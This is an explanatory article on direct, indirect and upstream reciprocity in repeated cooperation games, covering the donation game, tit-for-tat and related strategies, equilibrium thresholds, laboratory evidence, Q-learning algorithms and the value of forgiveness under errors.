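# Direct and indirect reciprocity: retaliation, forgiveness and credible signals in repeated cooperation

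## Repeated cooperation problems and the two kinds of reciprocity

Reciprocity means treating others according to how they have behaved. Biologists and economists use it to explain why unrelated individuals who act only in their own interest still make sacrifices to help one another. In direct reciprocity, people respond to how someone has treated them. For example, Ruth waters her neighbour's garden in July because he looked after her cat in May. In indirect reciprocity, people respond to how someone has treated others. For example, a man who has never met Daniel lends him a ladder because he has heard that Daniel drives elderly people to their hospital appointments.

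Neither of them had to help. Ruth could have accepted the free cat-sitting and let the garden dry out, and the man could have kept his ladder at home. If both are self-interested, their help needs an explanation.

### The donation game

The usual model of the problem is the donation game. A player who cooperates loses an amount c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. The table below shows the payoffs when b = 3, c = 1 and both players choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

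| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting brings 3 points instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. It is better by 1 point, the cost saved, whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that defection dominates. But if both players defect, they get 0 each when they could have had 2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* states this generally, for a benefit b and a cost c, as b > b − c and 0 > −c, although b − c > 0.

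LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that, because the gain from defecting is fixed in the donation game, average payoffs over a long game depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on the order of the moves. This is not true of every prisoner's dilemma.

In another version, only one player, the donor, has a choice, and the other receives. Two such donations made simultaneously give the table above. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), researchers who study reputation like the one-sided version because it leaves out direct reciprocity and isolates how an onlooker judges a donor from a single act.

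An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single game, because either player could gain a point by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, which shows that an equilibrium can be bad for every player. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

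### Repetition and the known last round

Ruth and her neighbour will still live next door to each other next month. To model this, suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability δ, called the continuation probability. If δ = 0.9, the expected number of rounds is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Over the whole game, two players who always cooperate can each expect 20 points, and two who always defect can each expect 0. We can also interpret δ as patience. The totals are the same for a player who is certain to keep playing but gives each round's payoff 90 per cent of the weight of the previous round's.

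Repetition lets a player base her choice on what the other did before. Defecting saves her 1 point now but may lose her several later, and the threat of that loss can sustain cooperation when δ is at least c/b, which is one third here.

A known last round removes the incentive to cooperate. If a game lasts exactly ten rounds and both players know it, neither can retaliate after round ten, so both defect in that round, as they would in a single game. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, works even if the length of the game isn't fixed. If the players know only that the game cannot go beyond round 100, the argument starts at round 100. It does require each player to be confident that the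 other will reason in the same way, which is a demanding assumption about real people.

The game with δ = 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average. But after any round, however many have gone before, the players can expect an average of nine more, because there is a 90 per cent chance of at least one more, an 81 per cent chance of at least two, and so on. They never reach a round they know to be the last, so backward induction cannot start.

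### Direct reciprocity: meeting again and remembering

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers brought the idea into biology in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), calling it reciprocal altruism. He asked how natural selection could favour an animal that helps a non-relative at a loss to itself, and answered that the recipient may later return the help. If helping sets the giver back only a little and benefits the receiver a lot, both are better off after an exchange.

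Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment with flycatchers, which attack owls that come near their nests, sometimes with help from neighbouring pairs. Experimenters tested whether pairs would help neighbours that had or had not helped them earlier. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked an owl near the neighbours that had helped, two stayed at their own nest, and none attacked an owl near the neighbours that had not helped.

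Direct reciprocity requires that the two parties have a good chance of meeting again, and that each recognise the other and remember what happened. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* argues that the demand on memory becomes a problem in large, well-connected populations, where people have many partners and can misread what any one of them did. Both parties must also be in a position to help, as Nowak (2006) points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*. Often only one of them is. People give to charities that will never give them anything, and help strangers they will not see again.

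### Indirect reciprocity: being seen and being talked about

The biologist Richard Alexander named and developed the idea of indirect reciprocity in books published in 1979 and 1987. *The basis of morality* (Sigmund 2013) collects his definitions. The reward for helping comes from the recipient in direct reciprocity, and from society at large or another individual in indirect reciprocity. Alexander had in mind two ways the reward could reach the helper. In the first, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. Later analysis found such circles fragile, because help must pass through several people before it returns to the first helper, and any member can break the chain. In the second, C sees A help B and later helps A, who then helps C. C thus uses what she saw to choose a partner for direct reciprocity.

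Cooperation can evolve even when recipients don't repay the players who helped them. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which the same two players almost never meet twice. Each player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when she helps and falls by one when she refuses. Donors check the recipient's score before deciding whether to help. In one simulation, 100 players had only 125 meetings per generation between them, far too few for recipients to repay their helpers directly. Players who helped anyone with a score of zero or more still took over the population. However, conditions favoured cooperation more than in the table above, because the benefit of help was ten times its cost rather than three times.

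People behave in a similar way when experimenters rule out a direct return. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reports an experiment that he and Wedekind ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms. A donor could see the recipient's earlier decisions and could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had on average been more generous than those who got none.

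Indirect reciprocity does not require the donor to meet the recipient again, but somebody has to observe what she does, and the news has to reach the people she will meet later. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* models this by never matching two players more than once and varying the probability that a player observes other people's interactions. Outside the laboratory, much of the information travels as gossip. Milinski quotes David Haig of Harvard: "For direct reciprocity you need a face, for indirect reciprocity you need a name." Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. A group also needs a social norm, a rule that turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation.

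A known end weakens reputation as an incentive to cooperate, just as it weakens the threat of retaliation, because a good reputation is worth nothing to someone who will never need help again. Milinski reports a test in which groups of six alternated between rounds where players could help one another and rounds of a public goods game, in which each player decides whether to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Players kept the same pseudonym throughout, and contributions stayed high. After round 16 the experimenters told some groups that only public goods rounds would follow, and contributions collapsed. Players stopped contributing once they knew that their reputation could no longer benefit them, but they had not reasoned back from the end and defected from the start, as backward induction predicts.

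The two kinds of reciprocity can lead to opposite choices. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) gives an example in which Bob has treated Alice well, but she notices that he defects with others. Alice would cooperate with him next time if she followed direct reciprocity, but defect if she followed indirect reciprocity.

### Upstream reciprocity

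Sometimes a person who has received help passes it on to someone outside the original exchange. Most researchers call this upstream or generalized reciprocity, and Trivers mentioned something like it in 1971 as "generalised altruism". *The Social Contagion of Generosity* describes a customer at a Winnipeg drive-through who paid for the next customer's coffee one morning in December 2012. That customer paid for the one behind, and so did the following 226.

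This could count as indirect reciprocity by Alexander's definition, since any return to the giver must come from a third party, but the basis of the decision is different. The man who lends Daniel his ladder is responding to Daniel's record, while the customer in the queue knows nothing about the driver behind her and is responding to her own good luck. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, uses "upstream" for help that follows reputation and "downstream" for help passed on, the reverse of the common usage. His account of the feelings involved is more useful. He associates admiration with help that follows reputation and gratitude with help passed on.

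Gratitude alone gives self-interested agents little reason to keep a chain going. A driver who takes her free coffee and leaves saves the price of the next order, and nobody later treats her worse for it. Theory predicts that such cooperation will not last. *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2016) reports large laboratory games of chained gifts in which cooperation did not last.

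### The basic strategies

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. Many of the best-known strategies for direct reciprocity depend only on the previous round. The table gives the next move, cooperate (C) or defect (D), after each possible outcome of that round, with the player's own payoff from the round in brackets. All the strategies listed except "always defect" normally start with cooperation.

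| Strategy | Both cooperated (2) | Only the partner defected (−1) | Only the player defected (3) | Both defected (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C with probability q, otherwise D | C | C with probability q, otherwise D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

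Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, and the generous version sometimes cooperates after a defection. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. It needs only one round of memory because a player who has begun defecting can tell from her own last move that she should continue. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that earned a payoff of 2 or 3 and changes one that earned 0 or −1. Some natural strategies do not fit the table. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it needs two rounds of memory.

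In indirect reciprocity, the counterpart of tit-for-tat is to help recipients with a good reputation and refuse the rest. Nowak and Sigmund stress that a tit-for-tat player relies on her own experience with a partner, while a player who goes by reputation draws on other people's. Using other people's experience is a great advantage for anyone who deals with many partners a few times each.

### Subgame perfection

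Two tit-for-tat players with δ = 0.9 are in equilibrium. Each expects 20 points from steady cooperation, and neither can do better by changing her plan alone. Suppose Ruth's neighbour has just defected while she cooperated. Under tit-for-tat, she defects now, while he copies her last move and cooperates. They then swap roles every round. Ruth's payoffs run 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, and she can expect about 11 points. If she overlooks the defection and cooperates, mutual cooperation resumes at once and she can expect 20, so she would rather not carry out the retaliation that her strategy prescribes.

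A stricter requirement, subgame perfection, excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no player gains by deviating alone after any possible history, including histories that would never occur if everybody followed the plan. Tit-for-tat fails this requirement in this example. A pair of grim trigger players meets it because, after a defection, each expects the other to defect forever, and cooperating with someone who always defects only loses a point a round.

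### Two kinds of error

Players make mistakes, so histories that the plan rules out still occur. Nowak speaks of "trembling hands" and "fuzzy minds". An implementation error occurs when a player intends one move and makes the other, as when the neighbour means to feed Ruth's cat but his train breaks down. A perception error occurs when a player makes the intended move but someone sees it wrongly, as when the neighbour feeds the cat but Ruth finds an empty bowl and concludes that he never came.

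Models differ in which of these errors they allow. In Sigmund's model, intended help fails with a fixed probability. Pal and colleagues assume that the two players in an interaction always see it correctly, but that each onlooker independently has some chance of mistaking cooperation for defection or the reverse.

Between two tit-for-tat players, a single error of either kind sets off the same alternating retaliation, but the players know different things about what went wrong. After the train breakdown, both neighbours can agree that the cat went hungry, and he knows the fault was on his side. After the misread bowl, he isn't aware of any fault. When Ruth leaves his garden to dry out, she believes she is answering a defection, while he sees an unprovoked one. With reputation, the disagreement can spread further, since an onlooker who misreads one act may think well of a donor's victim and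 badly of the donor while everyone else thinks well of both.

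## How a partner's retaliation sustains cooperation

### The threat of permanent defection

Grim trigger carries the harshest threat a partner can make. Suppose Ruth's neighbour plays it and neither of them has defected yet. If Ruth cooperates in every round, she earns b − c each time, and her expected total is

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she earns b, because he is still cooperating in this round. From the next round on he defects whatever she does, so the best she can do is defect as well and earn nothing. Her total is b. Cooperating is therefore at least as good for her when

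(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, and at δ = 0.9 Ruth compares 20 points with 3. Defecting later would not help her, since she faces the same comparison in every round while both cooperate.

If δ is below the threshold, no other threat can keep both players cooperating in every round. Ruth can always earn at least 0 by defecting, and grim trigger already keeps her at 0 for ever, so her neighbour cannot threaten anything worse. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold. Each time Ruth defects against a tit-for-tat player, she saves c now but loses b in the next round, when he copies her. That lost benefit is worth δb to her today, so she gains by defecting only if c is greater than δb.

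### How long a punishment has to be

At δ = 0.9, permanent defection is far more than the example requires. Ruth would save 1 point by defecting and lose 2 points in each of an expected nine later rounds, 18 in all. Suppose instead that after any defection both players defect for T rounds and then go back to cooperating. Ruth still saves c, but now she loses b − c in only T rounds, so the punishment deters her if

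c ≤ (b − c)(δ + δ² + … + δ^T).

The table gives the right-hand side for c = 1 and δ = 0.9. A punishment is long enough once the figure reaches 1.

| Benefit b | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.80 | 3.42 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 2.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.22 |

One round of retaliation is enough to deter defection at b = 3, two at b = 2 and three at b = 1.5. When players gain less from cooperating, they lose less in each round without it, so deterrence takes more rounds. At b = 1.1, even permanent retaliation fails because the defector loses only 0.9.

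The threat is credible because a player who cooperated alone during the punishment would lose a point without shortening it. Two win-stay, lose-shift players punish for one round without keeping count. After one of them defects, both defect once and then both cooperate again. A single round of punishment deters defection only if δ ≥ c/(b − c). This threshold is one half in the example rather than one third, so the milder threat works only on more patient players.

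### The folk theorem

Retaliation can sustain many arrangements besides steady cooperation. Suppose Ruth cooperates in every round and her neighbour only in every second one, and each will defect forever if the other breaks this pattern. If they start with a round in which both cooperate, then at δ = 0.9 Ruth can expect about 6 points and her neighbour about 25. This is a poor deal for her, but she has no reason to leave it, because defecting would bring her at most 3 points in total and carrying on is always worth at least 4.

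Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that leave each of them better off than some equilibrium of the single game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in a subgame perfect equilibrium two patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each more than the minimum to which the other can hold them. In some games this minimum is lower than the player's payoff in any equilibrium of the single game. After a deviation, each player acts to hold the other to that minimum for a set number of rounds, because refusing would bring further punishment. In the donation game the minimum is 0, the same as the payoff from mutual defection, so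 Friedman's simpler threat can sustain all the same payoffs.

Results like this are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the idea before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved a version for long games with a known last round. If there is even a small chance that a player is "irrational" in a suitable way, such as being committed to a strategy like grim trigger, backward induction no longer works and the same range of outcomes becomes possible.

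The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Permanent defection is an equilibrium however high δ is. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) recall in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called the theory "somewhat disappointing" for its lack of sharp predictions.

### Axelrod's tournaments

To find a good strategy, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament between computer programs submitted mainly by experts in game theory, which he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen people or teams entered, and Axelrod added a program that moved at random. According to Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran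 the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod described a second tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Its 62 entrants knew the results of the first and could design their programs accordingly. The matches no longer had a fixed last round, and tit-for-tat, again entered by Rapoport, won again.

Tit-for-tat did well in Axelrod's tournament without ever outscoring an opponent in a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it never defects more often than its partner and can at best draw. It would have ranked poorly if Axelrod had counted matches won, but he counted total points. Tit-for-tat scored well because it earned the full rewards of cooperation with every program willing to cooperate and lost little to the others.

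How well retaliation works in a tournament depends on the other entrants. Suppose tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect enter a tournament with the running example's payoffs and δ = 0.9, and each also plays a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat has an expected score of 39 points, compared with 33 for always defect and 30 for always cooperate. If a second unconditional cooperator joins, always defect has the highest expected score, with 63 points to tit-for-tat's 59. Axelrod's entrants were mostly people who had thought about retaliation, and another strategy could have won if more of the entries had been easy to exploit.

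Both tournaments also ran without errors, so tit-for-tat avoided the alternating retaliation that a single mistake sets off. Later programs have done better in tournaments of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes strategies trained by machine learning, most of which use many past rounds rather than one, and presents them as the best performers then known. The tournaments are good evidence that a simple retaliator can prosper among sophisticated opponents, but they don't establish that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general.

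### Repeated games in the laboratory

People do not necessarily use the strategies that win tournaments. In experiments, researchers make the ending uncertain by drawing lots after each round to decide whether the game continues. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan first did this in 1978, raising the probability of another round, δ, from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. But their subjects faced a programmed opponent, played one repeated game under each condition, and were not paid in proportion to their points.

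In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students play many games for money, each against a new person. A roll of a four-sided die determined whether a game continued. After their first three games under a condition, the students cooperated about 9 per cent of the time in one-round games, 27 per cent when the probability of another round (δ) was 1/2, and 38 per cent when it was 3/4.

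Students in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated less when they knew which round was the last, after which no one could retaliate. The experiment compared games of exactly four rounds with games that might always continue, which also averaged four rounds at δ = 3/4. In the first round 35 per cent cooperated in the fixed-length games, compared with 46 per cent in the others. By the fourth round the figures were 11 and 35 per cent. The known ending clearly affected the students, though they did not reason all the way back from it.

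He also chose two sets of payoffs that fell on either side of the equilibrium condition. In a general prisoner's dilemma, the grim trigger threshold is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and the payoff from mutual defection. (In the donation game this is c/b.) The thresholds were about 0.54 and 0.45, so at δ = 1/2 mutual cooperation was an equilibrium only under the second set. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds under the first set and 19 per cent under the second. Because the payoffs differed by no more than 10 points on a scale of 100, this is unusually direct support for the theory, even though most pairs did not cooperate under either set.

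Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools more than 157,000 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. It uses a statistical model fitted to the newer data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of Roth and Murnighan's game, which had payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1.

| Continuation probability | First game played | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
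| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, which explains why Roth and Murnighan found that it had so little effect. With practice, players learn to cooperate when retaliation can deter defection and to defect when it can't.

### Why a cooperative equilibrium is not enough

Across the pooled experiments, 14 per cent of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 per cent when it was. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from their own experiments that cooperation takes hold among experienced players only when it is an equilibrium. But being an equilibrium is not sufficient. Two of the experiments in the survey had δ = 0.875, far above both thresholds, yet 86 per cent of people cooperated in one and only about a third in the other.

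The two differed mainly in how much a player lost by cooperating with someone who defected. The grim trigger condition leaves out this loss because it is derived by assuming that the partner will cooperate, which real players can't be sure of. Suppose Ruth thinks her new neighbour plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If the neighbour plays grim trigger, Ruth earns 20 points by playing it too and 3 by always defecting, a gain of 17. If the neighbour always defects, Ruth gets 1 point less by playing grim trigger than by always defecting. She should cooperate if 17p ≥ 1 − p, that is, if p is at least 1/18.

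At δ = 0.9, she needs little confidence to cooperate. At δ = 0.4, which is still above the threshold of one third, she would need to be 75 per cent confident. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when a player who thinks the two possibilities equally likely would cooperate. In the donation game this requires δ ≥ 2c/(b + c), which is one half in the example.

Risk dominance, a stricter condition than equilibrium, predicts cooperation better, but still only loosely. In their seventh game, 56 per cent of players cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 16 per cent where it was not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in games played only once. Cooperation rates were high only where a player needed very little confidence in her partner to justify cooperating.

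Past experience also affects whether people cooperate, as we would expect if the choice depends on beliefs. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though the new partner was almost always someone else. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted cooperation rates in experiments they had not used to fit their model. The model assumes that people learn only whether to cooperate in the first round, and then react to the previous round. A group's early luck can therefore push it towards trust or defection when the payoffs don't clearly favour either.

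### The strategies people use

A player's strategy is hard to infer from her moves. If two people cooperate throughout, each might be playing grim trigger, tit-for-tat or always cooperate, because neither has faced a defection. Researchers therefore either ask players to write down a complete plan or estimate which mixture of strategies best fits their choices over many games. Both methods point to always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which together accounted for most of the play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette review. Few people cooperated unconditionally, and win-stay, lose-shift was never common.

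People do retaliate, as the theory requires, but many choose tit-for-tat, which sometimes calls for retaliation that is not worth carrying out. They seem to cooperate mostly for strategic reasons. In one study in the survey, players said their main motive was to earn the most points in the long run. In a dictator game, one person decides how much money to give another. People who gave more in this game cooperated more than others only in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium, meaning that retaliation could not make it worthwhile.

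### Learning algorithms in the same game

Economists are interested in whether software can learn to cooperate in this way, partly because pricing programs might learn to keep prices high together. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with programs that use Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. In the main version, the program stores an estimate of the long-run value of each move after each possible outcome of the previous round. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate but sometimes moves at random, and random moves become rarer over time. After each round, it adjusts its estimate for the move it just made towards the payoff received plus δ times the highest estimate for the next round. Two programs train together until neither has changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they have played a billion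 rounds in total.

The researchers varied δ and the reward for mutual cooperation to make twelve versions of the game. They recruited 240 people for four of these and took the human results for the rest from earlier experiments. The table shows average cooperation when the payoffs were 40 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection, 50 for defecting alone and 12 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.4 and risk dominant once δ reaches about 0.61.

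| Continuation probability | People | Algorithms, standard exploration | Algorithms, much more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 55% | 85% |

With standard exploration, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With more exploration, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people where cooperation was most rewarding, but less than before in many of the other versions. The gap was largest at δ = 0.75, where most people came to cooperate and the algorithms almost never did, although both theoretical conditions held. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate more because they have a lifetime of practice and can work out what a partner intends, while an algorithm starts with no experience.

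*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) emphasises instead that people and Q-learning programs cooperate under similar conditions. The two findings are compatible. Changes in patience and rewards shift cooperation in the same direction in both groups, but the groups cooperate at different levels and by different means.

When the incentives to cooperate were strong, people relied on tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants. The algorithms sometimes learned tit-for-tat, but more often learned either win-stay, lose-shift or a rule that the researchers call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two algorithms using this last rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a partner who always defects can exploit the rule every second round. More than half the algorithms learned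 it when the reward for cooperation was 48 and δ was at least 0.9. It can arise when two algorithms are stuck in mutual defection and their estimates of the value of defecting fall until both try cooperating at about the same time, which brings a good result that reinforces the move.

Cooperation between Q-learning programs does not prove that retaliation sustains it. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found cycles of cooperation even between programs that have no memory of past moves and so cannot retaliate.

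The algorithms in the main comparison kept the same partner throughout training, whereas people changed partners after every game. When Kasberger and colleagues rotated partners within groups of ten, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and most of the algorithms that still cooperated used grim trigger. But cooperation fell below 10 per cent, except at δ = 0.95 with the two higher rewards.

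## Mistakes, and how much forgiveness pays

### Forgiving when nobody makes mistakes

The threat of retaliation helps Ruth as long as her neighbour believes it, but carrying it out can cost her more than letting the matter go. When both played tit-for-tat and he had just defected, she could expect about 11 points from retaliating and 20 from cooperating. The general formulas show when forgiving is better. Suppose that moves never go wrong. If Ruth retaliates, the two take turns at defecting, and her total is

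b − δc + δ²b − δ³c + … = (b − δc)/(1 − δ²).

If she cooperates instead, both cooperate in every round from now on, and her total is (b − c)/(1 − δ). Forgiving is better when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > (b − δc)/(1 − δ²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ) gives (b − c)(1 + δ) > b − δc. The left-hand side expands to b − c + δb − δc, so the condition simplifies to δb > c, or δ > c/b.

Tit-for-tat deters defection under the same condition, so players who are patient enough to cooperate because of the threat of retaliation are too patient to want to carry it out against each other. Below the patience threshold, Ruth would want to retaliate, but the threat would be too weak to stop anyone from defecting.

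After a round of mutual defection, waiting for the other player to cooperate first loses just as much, because two tit-for-tat players would then defect for ever and earn nothing. In the running example, Ruth could give up 1 point by cooperating alone once. Her neighbour would then copy her, and she could expect 18 points from the later rounds.

All this depends on the neighbour answering cooperation with cooperation. If he plays grim trigger, he will never cooperate again, and Ruth loses a point each time she tries to forgive him. But if he knows that she will forgive every defection, he has no reason to cooperate. She therefore has to forgive some defections, but not so many that he gains by defecting.

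### What one slip does to tit-for-tat

Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other if neither makes mistakes, but if errors are possible, one of them will eventually defect by accident. In the table, the neighbour means to cooperate in round 2 but can't because his train breaks down.

| Round | Ruth | Neighbour | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | C | D | The neighbour slips |
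| 3 | D | C | Each copies the other's last move |
| 4 | C | D | Each copies the other's last move |
| 5 | D | C | Each copies the other's last move |

In round 6 Ruth is due to cooperate and her neighbour to defect. If he cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation resumes. If she defects by mistake, both go on defecting until one of them slips again. That slip returns them to taking turns defecting, and the next may lead either to mutual cooperation or back to mutual defection.

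When errors are rare, the pair spends about a quarter of a long game in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, so each player cooperates half the time. Let ε be the chance that a move goes wrong, and x the probability that a player cooperates in a given round. Her partner then cooperates in the next round with probability (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x). The distance from one half is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ε each round, so the probability of cooperation tends to one half for any error rate above zero. Average payoffs in the running example fall from nearly 2 points a round to 1.

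Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance. But lower noise delays the damage, and many relationships end before it happens. At δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players still cooperate in about 92 per cent of their moves when one move in a hundred is an error, and in 74 per cent when one in twenty is.

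If the neighbour slipped, he could end the exchange by apologising, or by accepting Ruth's retaliation without retaliating in turn, a strategy known as contrite tit-for-tat. But if Ruth misread an empty bowl, he has nothing to be contrite about, and it is safer for her to let some defections pass.

### The ceiling on generosity

Suppose the neighbour plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives a defection with probability q. Because he looks only at Ruth's last move, each of her choices affects exactly one of his. If she defects, she saves c now. In the next round he cooperates with probability q instead of for certain, which costs her (1 − q)b, worth (1 − q)δb today. Cooperating is at least as good for her when

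c ≤ (1 − q)δb, or q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the ceiling is 1 − 1/2.7, or about 0.63, so the neighbour can overlook almost two defections in three without giving Ruth a reason to defect. Without discounting, the ceiling would be 1 − c/b, or two thirds. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives the same limit for cooperative equilibrium strategies of this type.

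Above the ceiling, Ruth does best by defecting in every round. If the neighbour forgave 80 per cent of defections, she could expect 24.6 points from always defecting, compared with 20 from always cooperating. Below the ceiling, she does best by cooperating in every round, even after he has defected. Two equally generous players therefore cooperate in equilibrium there, but neither would want to retaliate when the strategy calls for it. At the ceiling itself, 0.63, Ruth can expect the same total whatever she does, so she has no reason to depart from her strategy after any history, and the equilibrium is subgame perfect. Pal and colleagues prove a related result for the limit of rare errors, that every level of generosity below the ceiling is compatible with a cooperative equilibrium and none above it is.

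Even a little generosity repairs most of the harm from errors. If both players are generous, the same kind of calculation as before gives the long-run cooperation rates below.

| Chance of forgiving a defection, q | One error in 100 moves | One error in 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 91% |

Molander also concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without exposing a player to exploitation. Frequent mistakes make this generosity more useful, but they also lower the limit on it, because a partner who means to retaliate will sometimes cooperate by mistake. With an error rate of ε, the limit becomes 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)δb), or about 0.59 in the example with one error in twenty.

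The ceiling protects a generous player from partners who respond to incentives, but not from one who always defects. Against such a partner, tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing afterwards, whereas generous tit-for-tat at the ceiling can expect to lose nearly 7 in total. How much a player gains from generosity therefore depends on who else is in the population.

In 1992, Nowak and Sigmund simulated strategies that respond, with some randomness, to the partner's last move. Defectors prospered at first by exploiting the more cooperative strategies, then tit-for-tat displaced the defectors, and generous tit-for-tat displaced tit-for-tat. According to Discover magazine's account of their work, generous players cannot establish themselves without harsher players, who first displace the defectors and then disappear.

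### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift corrects a mistaken defection without relying on chance. If both players use it, they both defect once after the mistake and then return to cooperation. If Ruth wrongly thinks her neighbour defected, she defects in the next round, and the same sequence follows.

Because win-stay, lose-shift retaliates so briefly, it is an equilibrium only if δ ≥ c/(b − c), even without errors. This is impossible if b is less than 2c. Under the same condition, the strategy is also subgame perfect, which is a stricter test, because both players gain by cooperating again after the round of mutual defection. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, only three strategies that use one round of memory and never randomise cooperate fully with copies of themselves when errors are rare. Of these, only win-stay, lose-shift can be an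 equilibrium.

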